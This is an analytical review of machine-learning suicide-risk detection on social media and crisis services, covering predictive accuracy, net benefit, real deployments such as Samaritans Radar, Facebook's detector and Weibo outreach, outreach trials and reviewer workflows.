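Some of the review's evidence is weak, as only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias. The low sensitivity also depends on the cut-off. When a study gave results for several cut-offs, the reviewers generally used those for the highest-scoring 5% of people. A lower cut-off would miss fewer cases but produce more false alarms. The AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, and it was only 0.69 for suicide in cohort studies.

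Given the review's findings, it is very unlikely that a platform could predict suicide deaths with useful accuracy. Models with access to diagnoses and past hospital treatment have not done so, even among patients whose risk is far above average. The findings don't show how accurately models detect current suicidal thoughts from posts.

### Can screening be worthwhile with a low PPV?

This dispute long predates the use of machine learning to predict suicide. In 1983 the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny published a study in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were false alarms and more than half of the suicides occurred among people rated low-risk. In *Pokorny's complaint*, Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) argue that later studies have given similar results and that services should instead aim to give all patients an adequate standard of care.

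British guidance similarly advises clinicians not to use risk tools to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment, as quoted in *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture*. In the United States, an expert panel found too little evidence in 2022 to recommend for or against screening the population for suicide risk, according to *Prevalence of suicide risk among a national sample of individuals*.

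Researchers who develop prediction models think the critics go too far. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, another systematic review, identifies five models that performed well on new patients and calls blanket criticism of such models unsupported by evidence. It also finds that over 90% of models had never been tested externally.

For social media, the best argument against the critics is that a platform can look for present suicidal ideation, which is far more common than death by suicide. In the American survey, 5.3% of adults had serious thoughts of suicide over a year. At that prevalence, SAIPH's rates would give a PPV of about 18%, and the Instagram model from Hawaii, which was tested against survey answers, would have a PPV of about 26%. A weekly scan would have lower PPVs because fewer people have such thoughts in any one week. The Instagram model would also miss about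 half of the people with ideation.

Some people whom a study counts as false alarms may still need help. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* tested a model on text conversations with crisis counsellors and found real signs of higher risk in many of the model's false positives. False alarms on a crisis line are therefore less wasteful. On a general platform, where people write about all sorts of topics, false positives may show such signs less often.

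This argument works only if the platform judges its system by what it does for people with suicidal thoughts. García-Martínez and colleagues warn against treating the detection of such thoughts as a prediction of death, and a platform would be doing that if it justified its system by the number of suicides.

#### Cheap and kind responses

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that a low PPV may be acceptable if a flag does no harm and the response has other benefits. They cite an economic study of American primary care, which estimated that safety planning and follow-up calls would be cost-effective at a PPV of 0.8% for attempts or 0.07% for deaths. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, would need a PPV of 1.7% for attempts or 0.2% for deaths.

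By that standard, the PPV of 0.1% that Spittal and colleagues give for suicide in the general population would be high enough for the calls. A system with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% would flag about 5,000 of 100,000 people, including five of the ten who would die by suicide within a year. If the calls prevented one of those five deaths, callers would have to reach about 5,000 people to save one life. Some health services might accept that, but the economic study was about patients in primary care, and people who receive an unexpected message from a platform may respond differently.

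Spittal and colleagues object that when sensitivity is below 50%, most people who could benefit from the response never receive it. This is a good reason not to withhold help from people who aren't flagged, but the objection is weaker on a platform where nobody would otherwise have received help.

If a message were free and harmless, though, the platform could send it to everyone without analysing anyone's posts. Screening is useful only for responses that are inexpensive and harmless enough to tolerate many false alarms, but too expensive, intrusive or easy to ignore to give to every user. A personal message from a trained counsellor might qualify. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* concludes that low PPV rules out basing coercive measures, such as involuntary psychiatric detention, on these models. It also notes that the harm from police wellness checks may differ between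 groups.

#### Scores and queues

Fazel, Runeson and colleagues, in *Risks and benefits of probabilistic suicide risk tools*, object to judging a tool by its PPV at one cut-off. They developed OxSATS, which estimates a person's probability of suicide after self-harm and has no fixed cut-off. They were responding to Cockburn and Large, who tried the tool on eight example patients in *A clinician's guide to probabilistic suicide risk prediction tools* and warned of its pitfalls. Fazel and colleagues point out that the alternative, clinicians' own predictions, is also imperfect. In the one study they know of that measured such predictions after self-harm, the AUC was 0.54, close to guessing, while OxSATS had 0.76. The two figures come from different patients, so they aren't directly comparable.

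A probability is more informative than a label, and a clinician can weigh it alongside everything else the patient says. A platform with millions of users can't interview them all, so it has to set a score above which a person reviews the account. Because few users are suicidal, many of the accounts above that score will be false alarms.

Another defence is that a system can set the order in which people review cases without determining who gets treatment. At Cerebral, crisis specialists read every flagged message and other staff still read the rest, so a false alarm took only a little of a specialist's time and someone still saw the messages the system missed. Specialists assessed flagged messages within a median of about ten minutes, compared with an average of more than nine hours before the system existed. Swaminathan and colleagues did not measure whether patients fared better as a result.

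Most social media platforms lack that last safeguard. If nobody reads the posts at the bottom of the queue, a low rank has the same effect as a decision not to respond. The argument from Cerebral therefore applies to helplines and clinics, where staff will eventually read every message, and to posts that users have already reported, but it doesn't justify scanning everyone.

### Choosing a cut-off by net benefit

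Kessler, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, argue that net benefit should replace PPV as the main test of a system. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* gives the formula:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p / (1 − p)

TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and n the number of people screened. The threshold p is the probability of being at risk at which flagging a person does as much good as harm on average. If a correct flag does r times as much good as a false alarm does harm, p is 1 / (1 + r), the same rule as for choosing between risk levels. The formula then subtracts 1/r of a correct flag for every false alarm.

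This example assumes a platform with 100,000 users, 1% of whom are at risk, and a choice between two cut-offs. The lower one has SAIPH's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 78.9%. The higher one has a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%. The lower cut-off flags 800 users correctly and 20,889 wrongly, so if r is 50, its net benefit is 800 − 20,889/50 = 382 correct flags per 100,000 people. The table shows the results for other values of r, with the best choice in bold.

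| Good from a correct flag relative to harm from a false alarm (r) | Flag nobody | Higher cut-off | Lower cut-off | Flag everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | **0** | −540 | −3,378 | −18,800 |
| 20 | 0 | **203** | −244 | −3,950 |
| 50 | 0 | 351 | **382** | −980 |
| 200 | 0 | 425 | **696** | 505 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 445 | 779 | **901** |

If the response is a wellness check that can do serious harm, r may be as low as 5, and the platform should flag nobody. If it is a harmless message, r may be 1,000, and the platform should send it to everybody. The system is useful only when r is between these extremes. Its PPV at the lower cut-off is 3.7% in every row, so PPV alone isn't enough to decide whether to use the system.

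Cerebral chose its own ratio by asking six people, including clinicians, business leaders and data scientists, how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis. They discussed their answers and settled on 20, which gives a threshold of 1/21, or 4.8%. That threshold is right only if the model's probabilities are accurate. In the company's data, the cut-off with the lowest weighted total of errors was 1%. None of the six took part as a patient, although patients bear most of the harm from a missed crisis.

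Net benefit also depends on prevalence. With r at 20, the lower cut-off does more harm than good in the table, but if 8.4% of users were at risk, as in SAIPH's test, it would have a net benefit of about 5,750. *An assessment of the relationship between clinical utility and predictive ability measures* therefore recommends adjusting net benefit to the average risk in the population that will use the model.

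The largest uncertainty is how much a correct flag helps. *Suicide prediction models*, a critical review, also favours net benefit over PPV, but notes that the necessary evidence on preventive interventions doesn't yet exist. If a message has no effect on the people who need it, r is zero and no cut-off is worthwhile.

### Flags and reviewers' time

The net benefit calculated here assumes that someone acts on every flag. Suppose the platform in the example has ten reviewers who can each check 50 accounts a day, or 2,500 a week in total. One scan produces 5,400 flags at the higher cut-off and 21,689 at the lower one. If reviewers open the flags in random order, they will reach about 208 of the 1,000 people at risk within a week when the higher cut-off is used. The lower cut-off flags more of those people, but reviewers will reach only about 92 of them in that week because a larger share of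 the flags are false alarms.

Sorting the flags by score would avoid this loss. Reviewers would then open the same 2,500 accounts at either cut-off, and the lower cut-off would only lengthen the backlog. To find more people, the platform would need more reviewers or a better model. Cerebral's specialists received about 25 flags a day from more than 100,000 messages in a month. With SAIPH's error rates, the same messages would have produced about 700 flags a day.

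Too many false alarms can also make reviewers less attentive (alarm fatigue). Seyedsalehi and Fazel acknowledge this as a risk of low PPV. At a PPV of 3.7%, a reviewer finds one real case in every 27 flagged accounts and may start to dismiss the ambiguous ones. Fewer people would then get help, even though the system would still flag 80% of real cases.

Reviewers see false alarms every day but don't see missed cases unless they look for them. *Beyond Simulations* describes such a search in 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot. A language model flagged conversations with possible signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and clinicians read those that the chatbot's safety classifier had not flagged. They confirmed 80 missed cases, although the chatbot had still offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The true number may be higher, because the clinicians did not read conversations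 that neither system had flagged.

Checking a random sample of unflagged accounts would avoid that blind spot, but the sample would have to be large. In the example with 1% prevalence and the lower cut-off, 200 of the 78,311 people without a flag are at risk, so 1,000 randomly chosen accounts would include only two or three of them. A reviewer who saw only their posts might not recognise even those.

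## What have platforms and charities done with such detection, and what came of it?

Charities and platforms have run suicide detection on live accounts since at least 2014. They have usually published how many people they flagged or contacted, but rarely what happened to them afterwards.

### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline for people in distress, launched Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014. The free app searched the public tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for words and phrases on a list. When it found a match, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on offering support. The app was meant to give people a second chance to notice a friend's distress. In its launch announcement, Samaritans stressed that alerts went only to the subscriber.

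The person who wrote the tweet therefore did not know about the alert. If Mara's former manager had subscribed, he could have received an email about her worst night without her knowing that he got such alerts.

Many of the people the charity wanted to protect objected. Samaritans later listed their concerns: Radar monitored people without telling them or asking for consent, it might make them censor their tweets, and bullies could use it as easily as friends. People with mental health problems also used Twitter to support one another, often using the phrases Radar searched for. In a petition, *Shut down Samaritans Radar*, critics added that the app was damaging trust in the charity and discouraging some people from phoning its helpline in a crisis. Deterring even a few callers could have outweighed the app's benefit, because people who phone a helpline have already decided to ask for help.

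The evidence behind the app was thin. Samaritans cited a 2013 study that found an association between the rate of worrying tweets and the suicide rate. Like SAIPH's county averages, this can't identify who is in danger. In a letter reproduced in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015), the UK's data protection regulator noted that most of the app's testers were connected to the project and that many were keen for it to succeed. The regulator also mentioned media reports that only 4% of alerts were genuine, but didn't explain where that figure came from. It is close to the PPV of 3.7% calculated earlier for SAIPH at a prevalence of 1%.

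Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, after nine days, and apologised a week later. It closed the app permanently in March 2015 and deleted the data, having concluded that Radar was "not the right online tool", as Civil Society reported. The regulator thought the app had probably breached data protection law but knew of no complaint that it had harmed anyone, though nine days was too short a time to learn much about harm or benefit.

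### Facebook's detector

Facebook sent the posts it flagged to its own staff rather than to the poster's friends. It had long asked users to report worrying posts, but users missed many and reported others too late. Facebook (2018) described how it addressed this in an engineering account, which it marked in 2021 as possibly outdated.

Facebook's engineers began with a list of keywords, which failed because people often use the language of suicide to exaggerate everyday annoyances. They then trained a model on posts that friends and family had reported, using reviewers' decisions as labels. According to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018), the negative examples at first came from all ordinary Facebook posts, and the model sent reviewers too many harmless ones. It became accurate enough to use after the team switched to posts that users had reported but reviewers had dismissed.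 Many of these were exaggerations, so the model could learn to distinguish them from posts that suggested a real risk.

The finished system worked in five steps:

1. One classifier scored the text of a post by its similarity to earlier posts that reviewers had judged suicidal.
2. A separate classifier did the same for friends' comments.
3. A random forest combined these scores with other details, such as the time of day, the day of the week and the type of post.
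4. If the combined score was high enough, the post went to a trained reviewer.
5. The reviewer decided whether to show the writer options for support. In serious cases, Facebook could also contact local emergency services.

The engineers later added neural networks, one of which learned from comments on posts that staff had escalated for a possible in-person visit. Friends commenting on those posts tended to ask where the writer was or whether anyone had heard from them, while they were more likely to offer a chat on less urgent posts. Timing mattered because, according to Card, experts consider the early morning and Sundays to be common times for suicidal thoughts. Text still accounted for about 80% of the weight in the best version.

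Comments help to distinguish a joke from a crisis, so Facebook's system had less information when a lonely person's post got no replies. The inputs that Facebook lists don't include a person's earlier posts, so the system assessed individual posts rather than posting histories.

### Three counts of wellness checks

Facebook has given three figures for the number of cases in which its software led to contact with emergency responders. Rosen gave the first in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, when the company began to extend the system from the United States to countries outside the European Union. Card gave the second, and Antigone Davis, then Facebook's head of safety, gave the third in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*.

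| Date | Published figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Over 100 wellness checks in a month | Rosen |
| September 2018 | Over 1,000 wellness checks since the work began in 2017 | Card |
| November 2018 | 3,500 reports in a year, or about ten a day | MPR News |

The last two figures are hard to reconcile, since the total could hardly have risen from just over 1,000 to 3,500 in about two months. Either Card's "over 1,000" was far below the true number, or Davis was counting something broader.

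None of these figures measures accuracy. Facebook would not disclose how many of the 3,500 cases were real emergencies, so the number could have been 3,000 or 300. The figures also don't show how many people in danger the system missed. To estimate the benefit, we would also need to know what would have happened without a visit, since some of these people had friends who were already trying to reach them.

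Mason Marks, a doctor and legal scholar, told MPR News that the company should also check for unintended effects. For example, people who fear a visit from the police may stop talking openly about suicide. Davis replied that releasing too many details could help people game the system. That is a reason to keep the model's workings secret, but not to withhold the share of checks that found a real emergency, since that figure would not help anyone evade the system.

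Rosen also reports that cases the software had marked as urgent reached local authorities twice as quickly as other reports. The software may not have caused this difference, because it picked out the most alarming cases, which reviewers might have handled faster anyway.

### What Meta does now

Meta, Facebook's parent company, describes a similar process today in *Suicide prevention*. It uses machine learning to look for worrying phrases and comments in posts and live video on Facebook and Instagram. Software also ranks the content that users report, so that staff see the most urgent cases first. Staff review each case, whether a friend or the software raised it, and in serious cases Meta asks emergency services to do a wellness check. Meta says these checks have saved lives, but gives no error rates or outcomes to support this.

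Meta's alerts to parents are a separate system and respond to searches instead of posts. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) announced them for Instagram in February. If a teenager makes several searches about suicide or self-harm in quick succession, a parent gets a message explaining this, with advice on how to talk about it. Instagram already blocked such searches and showed information about helplines instead.

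Meta's alerts about teenagers' searches related to suicide and self-harm reach only parents who have signed up to supervise their child's account (Ortutay, 2026). Meta announced the alerts during two trials involving the company, at least one of them over harm to children (Ortutay, 2026). In February, it was also building alerts for teenagers' conversations with its AI. The search alerts became available worldwide in August and by late October also covered searches on Facebook (Broderick, 2026).

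To set the threshold, Meta analysed how people search on Instagram and consulted its advisory group on suicide and self-harm. It settled on "a few searches within a short period of time". Meta chose to err on the side of caution, accepting that some parents will get an alert without real cause for concern, but it worries that too many needless alerts would make them less useful. This is the same trade-off as in the calculation of net benefit, but Meta doesn't publish the number of searches, the length of the period or the share of false alarms it expects.

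Unlike Radar, the system isn't secret, because Meta notifies both the parent and the teenager before the alerts begin. But a teenager may be searching because they are worried about a friend or preparing a school project, and plain terms such as "suicide" count towards the threshold. Someone who writes despairing posts but never searches for these terms would not trigger an alert.

### Outreach on Weibo

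Two Chinese projects went further and contacted people directly. Both monitored the comments under the last Weibo post of a young woman who died by suicide in 2012, where many people have since written about their own suicidal thoughts. Suicidal thoughts are far more common there than on Weibo as a whole, so a high PPV is much easier to achieve.

In the first project, Liu and colleagues ran a classifier on 387,823 comments from July 2017 to July 2018. It flagged 6.4% of them, and the team sent private messages to the 12,486 people who had written the flagged comments. Each message contained encouragement, details of hospitals and hotlines, a questionnaire and an offer to chat with a trained counsellor. About 44% of the recipients filled in the questionnaire or wrote back.

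Of the 1,403 people who gave valid answers, 90% reported thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves, and 52% had not sought help from anyone, so the outreach did find suicidal people who were getting no help. However, the respondents, 84% of whom were women, were only 11% of the people contacted. The rest may have been less suicidal, or too distressed to answer.

Liu and colleagues report that 69% of the recipients who rated the approach found it acceptable, but they counted any rating of 4 or higher on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The average rating was 4.35, and some recipients must have disliked the approach.

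To look for a benefit, the researchers took the people who had replied and compared their posts from the month before the counselling with those from the month after. Words about death fell from 0.37% to 0.31% of all words. Words about the future were 0.34% in both months when rounded to two decimal places, although the researchers report a statistically significant increase. There was no control group, and people whom a system flags at a bad time tend to improve even without help. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, known as regression to the mean.

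#### Did volunteers prevent 3,629 suicides?

The second project, "Tree Hole Action", relies on volunteers. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2021) report in *A Suicide Monitoring and Crisis Intervention Strategy Based on Knowledge Graph Technology* that it had 389, including more than 60 experts in psychiatry and psychology. Its software uses hand-written rules to rate each comment from 0 to 10, according to how definite a suicide plan seems and how soon the person might act. Comments rated 6 or higher go to the volunteers, who write to the person privately. For comments rated 8 or higher, they also try to trace family and friends. In an early check of 163 such warnings, the team judged 82% to be correct.

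The paper claims that the volunteers prevented 3,629 potential suicides between July 2018 and December 2020. That number comes from forms on which volunteers rated their own work:

| What the volunteers reported | People | Included in the 3,629? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a message and got no reply | 5,283 | No |
| Got a reply, or joined a rescue team | 2,804 | No |
| Exchanged several messages and eased the person's suicidal mood | 1,969 | Yes |
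| Made personal contact, or alerted family, employers or police, and temporarily prevented a suicide | 801 | Yes |
| Built up trust and temporarily prevented a suicide, or helped to stop a group suicide | 859 | Yes |

More than half of the 3,629 are therefore people whose mood, in the volunteer's opinion, improved during a conversation. The forms may also count some people more than once, because several volunteers can work on the same case. The forms from January 2019 to March 2020 add up to 7,844 people, more than twice the 3,236 high-risk users the software identified over a longer period, though volunteers may also have contacted people with lower ratings.

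If the 3,629 people had died at the 3.9% rate that McHugh and colleagues found among psychiatric patients with suicidal thoughts, about 140 of them would have died without help. The true number could be higher, because the volunteers concentrated on people with plans, but it is very unlikely to be close to 3,629. The project didn't track later attempts or deaths, so its effect on them is unknown. It may well have saved some lives, particularly where volunteers reached someone's family in time.

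### A detector for a US military network

RallyPoint is a social network for American service members and veterans, with nearly two million active users. Zuromski, Low and colleagues (*Detecting suicide risk among U.S. servicemembers and veterans*, 2024) trained a language model to find posts in which members mention their own suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The model also used details such as the type of post and the writer's standing on the site. The researchers put all of each person's posts in either the training data or the test data, never both.

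In the test, the model found 94 of 110 suicidal posts and wrongly flagged 52 of 1,169 others. Its sensitivity was 85%, its specificity 96% and its PPV 64%. But the team had used keywords to select posts for labelling, so suicidal posts were much more common in the test than on the site. If they made up 1% of live posts and the error rates stayed the same, the PPV would be about 16%. Specificity might be higher on ordinary posts, as it was at Cerebral. Zuromski and colleagues say the model still needs testing in live use.

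The labels also count past episodes, so a flag may refer to an attempt made decades ago. Of the suicidal posts, 91% were comments on something another member had written and 4% were status updates, so a system that analysed only status updates would have missed nearly all of them.

Zuromski and colleagues accepted more false alarms to miss fewer posts, because a flag leads only to a message that the member can scroll past. They would want a higher PPV before using the model for welfare checks or hospital admission. Their message addresses common reasons for not contacting a crisis line. A planned trial, listed on Syfrah, will randomly assign flagged members to receive either this message or only the site's usual response, a supportive note from a staff member, typically within 24 hours. The trial can therefore show whether the new message adds anything to the usual response, but not whether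 flagged members do better than they would with no response.

### Does contacting people help?

The RallyPoint message is adapted from one that Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested in 2017 on Koko, an app where users help one another manage negative emotions. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* describes the trial, in which Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions. Classifiers then identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, with human moderators handling the less certain cases. A crisis could also involve abuse by someone else.

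All 1,580 people received a list of crisis services. In one version, the app also asked how likely they were to use the services. Anyone who said they were not very likely to could read short answers to common worries, such as whether a call would bring the police.

Only 66% of the 1,580 people identified acknowledged that they were in crisis, although the classifiers had a PPV of 90% when measured against human labels on posts. About half of the others said the system was wrong, and the rest said they had been writing about someone else. But among those who denied a crisis and later answered a follow-up question, more than 40% said they had used a crisis service, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been real crises.

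Several hours later, Koko asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the group with the extra message said yes, compared with 39.8% of the other group, or one more person using a service for every 11 who got the extra message. But only 41% answered, and if everyone else is counted as not having used a service, the shares fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one more person in 23. The result is encouraging, but it relies on self-reports, and one of the researchers had co-founded Koko. The trial didn't measure suicide attempts, and because both groups received the list of services, it can't show whether identifying people helped them.

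A similar message had no immediate effect in the Netherlands. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited people who had taken a self-test on the Dutch helpline's website, had severe suicidal thoughts and were reluctant to make contact. They assigned half to receive a reply tailored to their main reason for holding back, and the others general advice. Of the 772 who finished, 33.1% of the first group and 35.7% of the second clicked the link to the helpline, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tailored reply did slightly increase how likely people said they were to get in touch later. These people had come to the site themselves, so the result may not apply to people whom a platform contacts unasked, but it is still a reason not to rely on the Koko result alone.

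There is little other research on online outreach. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of easily accessible help for adults with suicidal thoughts or behaviour, only three of them about outreach messages. It describes the findings as promising but mixed and calls for randomised trials where feasible.

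Studies outside social media have looked at more serious outcomes. In the United States, veterans who had contacted a crisis line received supportive letters for a year. University of Washington's *Caring letters show mixed results for veterans in crisis* says the letters led more of them to use mental health services. But the researchers randomised only whether a clinician or a fellow veteran signed the letters, according to The Incidental Economist's *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans*. Other differences between veterans who did and did not receive letters could therefore explain the result. The letters were not associated with deaths or suicide-related events, although MDedge notes that an earlier randomised trial of such letters found fewer suicides.

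More intensive contact has not clearly reduced attempts either. Pfeiffer, Abraham and colleagues (2025), in *Peer Support Intervention for Suicide Prevention Among High-Risk Adults in Michigan*, randomly assigned 455 adults who had been in psychiatric hospital for suicide risk to three months of peer support or to enhanced usual care. Within six months, 14.9% of the peer support group and 17.2% of the usual care group had attempted suicide, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the true effect were that small, a trial would need about 8,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A trial on a general platform, where attempts are much rarer, would need many more.

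## What should happen between a flag and a response?

Suppose Mara writes in her fifth post, after midnight, that she has been thinking about suicide, and a platform's model flags the post at the Ideation level. A defensible process would then take the flag through the steps below. Each step can correct some mistakes and introduce others.

| Step | What happens to Mara's flag | Error it can catch | Error it can add |
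|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic score | Her post moves ahead of less worrying ones in the queue | A crisis that no user has reported | A false alarm, or a missed case if the score is too low |
| Trained reviewer | Someone reads the post and the ones before it | A joke, a lyric or worry about somebody else | Dismissal of a real case |
| Graded response | A counsellor writes to her and offers to talk | A wrong risk level, since she can now correct it | Help that is too weak or too intrusive |
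| Follow-up | The counsellor writes again the next day | An unread message, or a turn for the worse overnight | Unwanted contact |
| Record of the outcome | Staff note what they did and what she told them | Mistakes that show up only across many cases | False confidence, if the record covers only people who reply |

### What reviewers can correct

Companies such as Meta rely on staff review as their main safeguard. But reviewers who see only flagged accounts can remove false alarms but not recover missed cases. On the earlier example platform, where 1,000 of 100,000 users are at risk, the higher cut-off flags 450 people correctly and 4,950 wrongly. If reviewers confirm nine in ten of the real cases and dismiss nine in ten of the false alarms, 405 real cases and 495 false alarms remain. PPV rises from 8% to 45%, while sensitivity falls from 45% to about 41%. The actual gain would probably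 be smaller, because reviewers read the same posts that the model misclassified.

Reviewers also differ from one another, even when they are doctors who examine people face to face. Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025) describes emergency physicians in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether to keep someone in a psychiatric hospital against their will. Some hospitalised 64% of the people they evaluated and others 93%. Patients saw whichever physician was free next, so the gap is due more to the physicians than to the patients. Reviewers with only a few posts to go on may well differ more. That is a good reason to require two independent opinions before anyone sends emergency services, unless there is no time.

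Alarm fatigue is easy to miss because a tired reviewer still closes cases. A platform can measure it by mixing posts that a panel has already rated into the queue, then checking whether reviewers recognise fewer of the serious ones late in a shift.

It is harder to detect when reviewers defer to the score. A reviewer who sees "Attempt" beside a post may read danger into it, and one who sees "Indicator" may skim. Reviewers should therefore record their own judgement before they see the score. Hiding the score altogether for a random tenth of cases would show how much seeing it changes their decisions. They would still know that the system had flagged the account, so the queue should also contain some unflagged accounts.

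The work can also harm the reviewers. Reading about despair all day may leave some distressed and others numb, and either state can affect their judgement. Someone who fears being blamed for a death may escalate every doubtful case. Shorter shifts, the right to hand over a case, regular supervision and access to counselling are sensible precautions. Testing reviewers on the panel-rated posts would help to show whether these measures keep their judgement steady.

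### Does a highlighted phrase show why the model decided?

A reviewer with little time needs to know where to look. The organisers of the 2026 IEEE BigData Cup, Li and colleagues, argued that clinicians find it hard to trust or apply a risk level that comes without evidence. Teams therefore had to assign a risk level to each post, copy out the phrases that supported it and identify which of 24 psychosocial factors it expressed. The overall score was

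S = 0.4 × weighted F1 for risk + 0.3 × phrase F1 + 0.3 × macro F1 for factors

These are three teams' results on labelled posts held back from training. The teams divided the data differently, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Entry | Risk level | Phrases | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* | 0.840 | 0.787 | 0.731 |
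| Li and colleagues, *Beyond Final-Token Classification* | 0.837 | 0.761 | 0.682 |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.809 | 0.761 | 0.556 |

The phrase scores are less impressive than they look. Annotators marked no supporting phrase in 588 of the 1,635 labelled posts. If an empty answer earns full credit on those posts, a system that never highlighted anything would score 0.36. A phrase also counts as correct if it contains the annotators' phrase or is part of it, within a limit on length. A system that returned "thinking about suicide" where annotators had marked "not thinking about suicide" would therefore be counted as correct, even though the meaning is reversed.

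Models detect some factors much more reliably than others. Hu and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.73 for access to means, which affects how urgent a case is, but only 0.48 for social support and 0.13 for meaning in life. A reviewer should not be reassured by protective factors that a model identifies so poorly. Even a correctly identified protective factor may offer little reassurance. The model instructions in *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* treat posting to seek help as a coping strategy, so the question Mara posted to strangers on her worst night would count as a protective factor.

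None of these systems shows that a highlighted phrase is the reason for the risk level. In *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA*, one set of trained models assigns the level and a different set copies out the phrases. Hu and colleagues also use a separate classifier, which looks for phrases around suicide-related words. In *Beyond Final-Token Classification*, Li and colleagues guarantee that every phrase appears word for word in the post. They caution that this doesn't prove that the phrase led to the prediction, because the model uses the whole post to assign the level.

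Developers can test whether a model's risk level for a post depends on a particular phrase by deleting the phrase and scoring the post again, then scoring the phrase alone. If the level stays the same after the deletion, the phrase wasn't necessary. If the phrase alone produces the same level, it was sufficient. But when a post states the same intention twice, deleting either sentence may not change the level even though the model relies on both.

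Highlighting can also make an error more convincing. Two of the systems, the one in *Beyond Final-Token Classification* and the one by Hu and colleagues, highlight no phrases when they rate a post Indicator, the lowest level. Of the 550 posts that Hu and colleagues' system rated Indicator, 37 belonged at a higher level. A reviewer looking at one of those 37 might take the low rating and the lack of highlighting as two separate reassurances, when both come from the same mistake. Highlighted phrases help reviewers find a passage quickly, but they still have to read the whole post.

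### A flag should start an assessment

Sorting people into risk levels and giving each level a different response is close to what clinicians in England are told not to do. NICE, which writes England's clinical guidelines, rules out using categories such as low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment or can be discharged. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, guidance for all mental health practitioners in England, calls the continued use of such categories unacceptable.

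Most patients who die by suicide had been rated as lower risk. About 17 people die by suicide in the UK each day, and five of them are in contact with mental health services. According to NHS England, staff had assessed four of those five as being at low or no risk when they last saw them. The ratings could still be informative. If staff gave the low ratings to 95% of patients, the other 5% would account for a fifth of the deaths and would be nearly five times as likely to die as the rest. But a service that reserved help for that 5% would still deny it to most of the people who die. Pokorny's 1983 study also found that most suicides were among patients rated as lower risk. *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture* quotes a later analysis of psychiatric inpatients, in which about 60% of suicides in the year after discharge were in the lower-risk group.

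American guidance is more ambivalent. *Assessment and Management of Patients at Risk for Suicide*, which discusses the guideline for US veterans and service members, notes that clinicians are expected to sort patients by level of risk, although no tool does so reliably. It adds that current machine learning models are no better than the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS).

The veterans' health service nevertheless offers platforms a useful model. According to *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models’ recognition of veteran suicide risk*, veterans first answer a short C-SSRS screener, and those with worrying answers then have a longer interview about their current risks, past suicidal behaviour and any preparations. The screener only determines who gets the interview. But the service then uses a table that links levels of risk to treatments, which is hard to reconcile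 with the British rules.

Huber, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Risk is dead. Long live risk*, welcome the British guidance's rejection of risk categories but object that clinicians must still write a "risk formulation". In NHS England's version, this is a shared account of what makes a person more or less safe. The objection is partly about wording, but it matters for platforms because a reviewer who has to fill in a box marked "risk" may copy the model's risk level into it.

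A platform could follow the guidelines by using the level only to decide who makes contact and how soon. A low score, or no flag, should never count against a person who asks for help. When staff pass a case to a clinician, they should describe what the person wrote and when, and say how worried they are. NHS England suggests stating concern with a timeframe, such as being very concerned about someone's safety today, and avoiding labels such as "high risk".

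### Matching the response to the danger

The table adapts the responses that Krishnan and colleagues assign to each level, but it separates past attempts from present danger, which many label schemes combine.

| What the reviewer finds | First response | Reason to do more |
|---|---|---|
| Distress or concern for someone else, without suicidal thoughts (Indicator) | Support resources that every user can open | The person asks for help |
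| Suicidal thoughts (Ideation), or a past attempt without present danger | A private message from a trained counsellor, with an offer to talk and make a safety plan | The person describes a plan or an intention to act |
| A plan, preparations or current self-harm (Behavior) | Contact with a clinician the same day, including help to limit access to means | The clinician can't reach the person or agree on a way to stay safe |
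| An attempt under way or about to happen (current Attempt) | Emergency services, with a mental health professional where possible | The responders can't find the person |

A safety plan is a written list that the person makes with a counsellor. It covers warning signs, ways of coping, people whose company helps, people to ask for support, professional contacts and ways to make the person's surroundings safer.

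Mara's fifth post mentions suicidal thoughts but no plan, so a counsellor would message her. The counsellor would learn more by asking an open question about what is on her mind than from another automatic score.

The US crisis line, 988, has a stricter test for using emergency services. Its counsellors must start an emergency intervention when someone is at imminent risk and attempts to calm the situation or agree on something less invasive have failed, according to Aubel, Lund and colleagues (2026), in *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*. A platform that hasn't yet spoken to the person hasn't tried anything less invasive, so it should make contact first unless the danger leaves no time.

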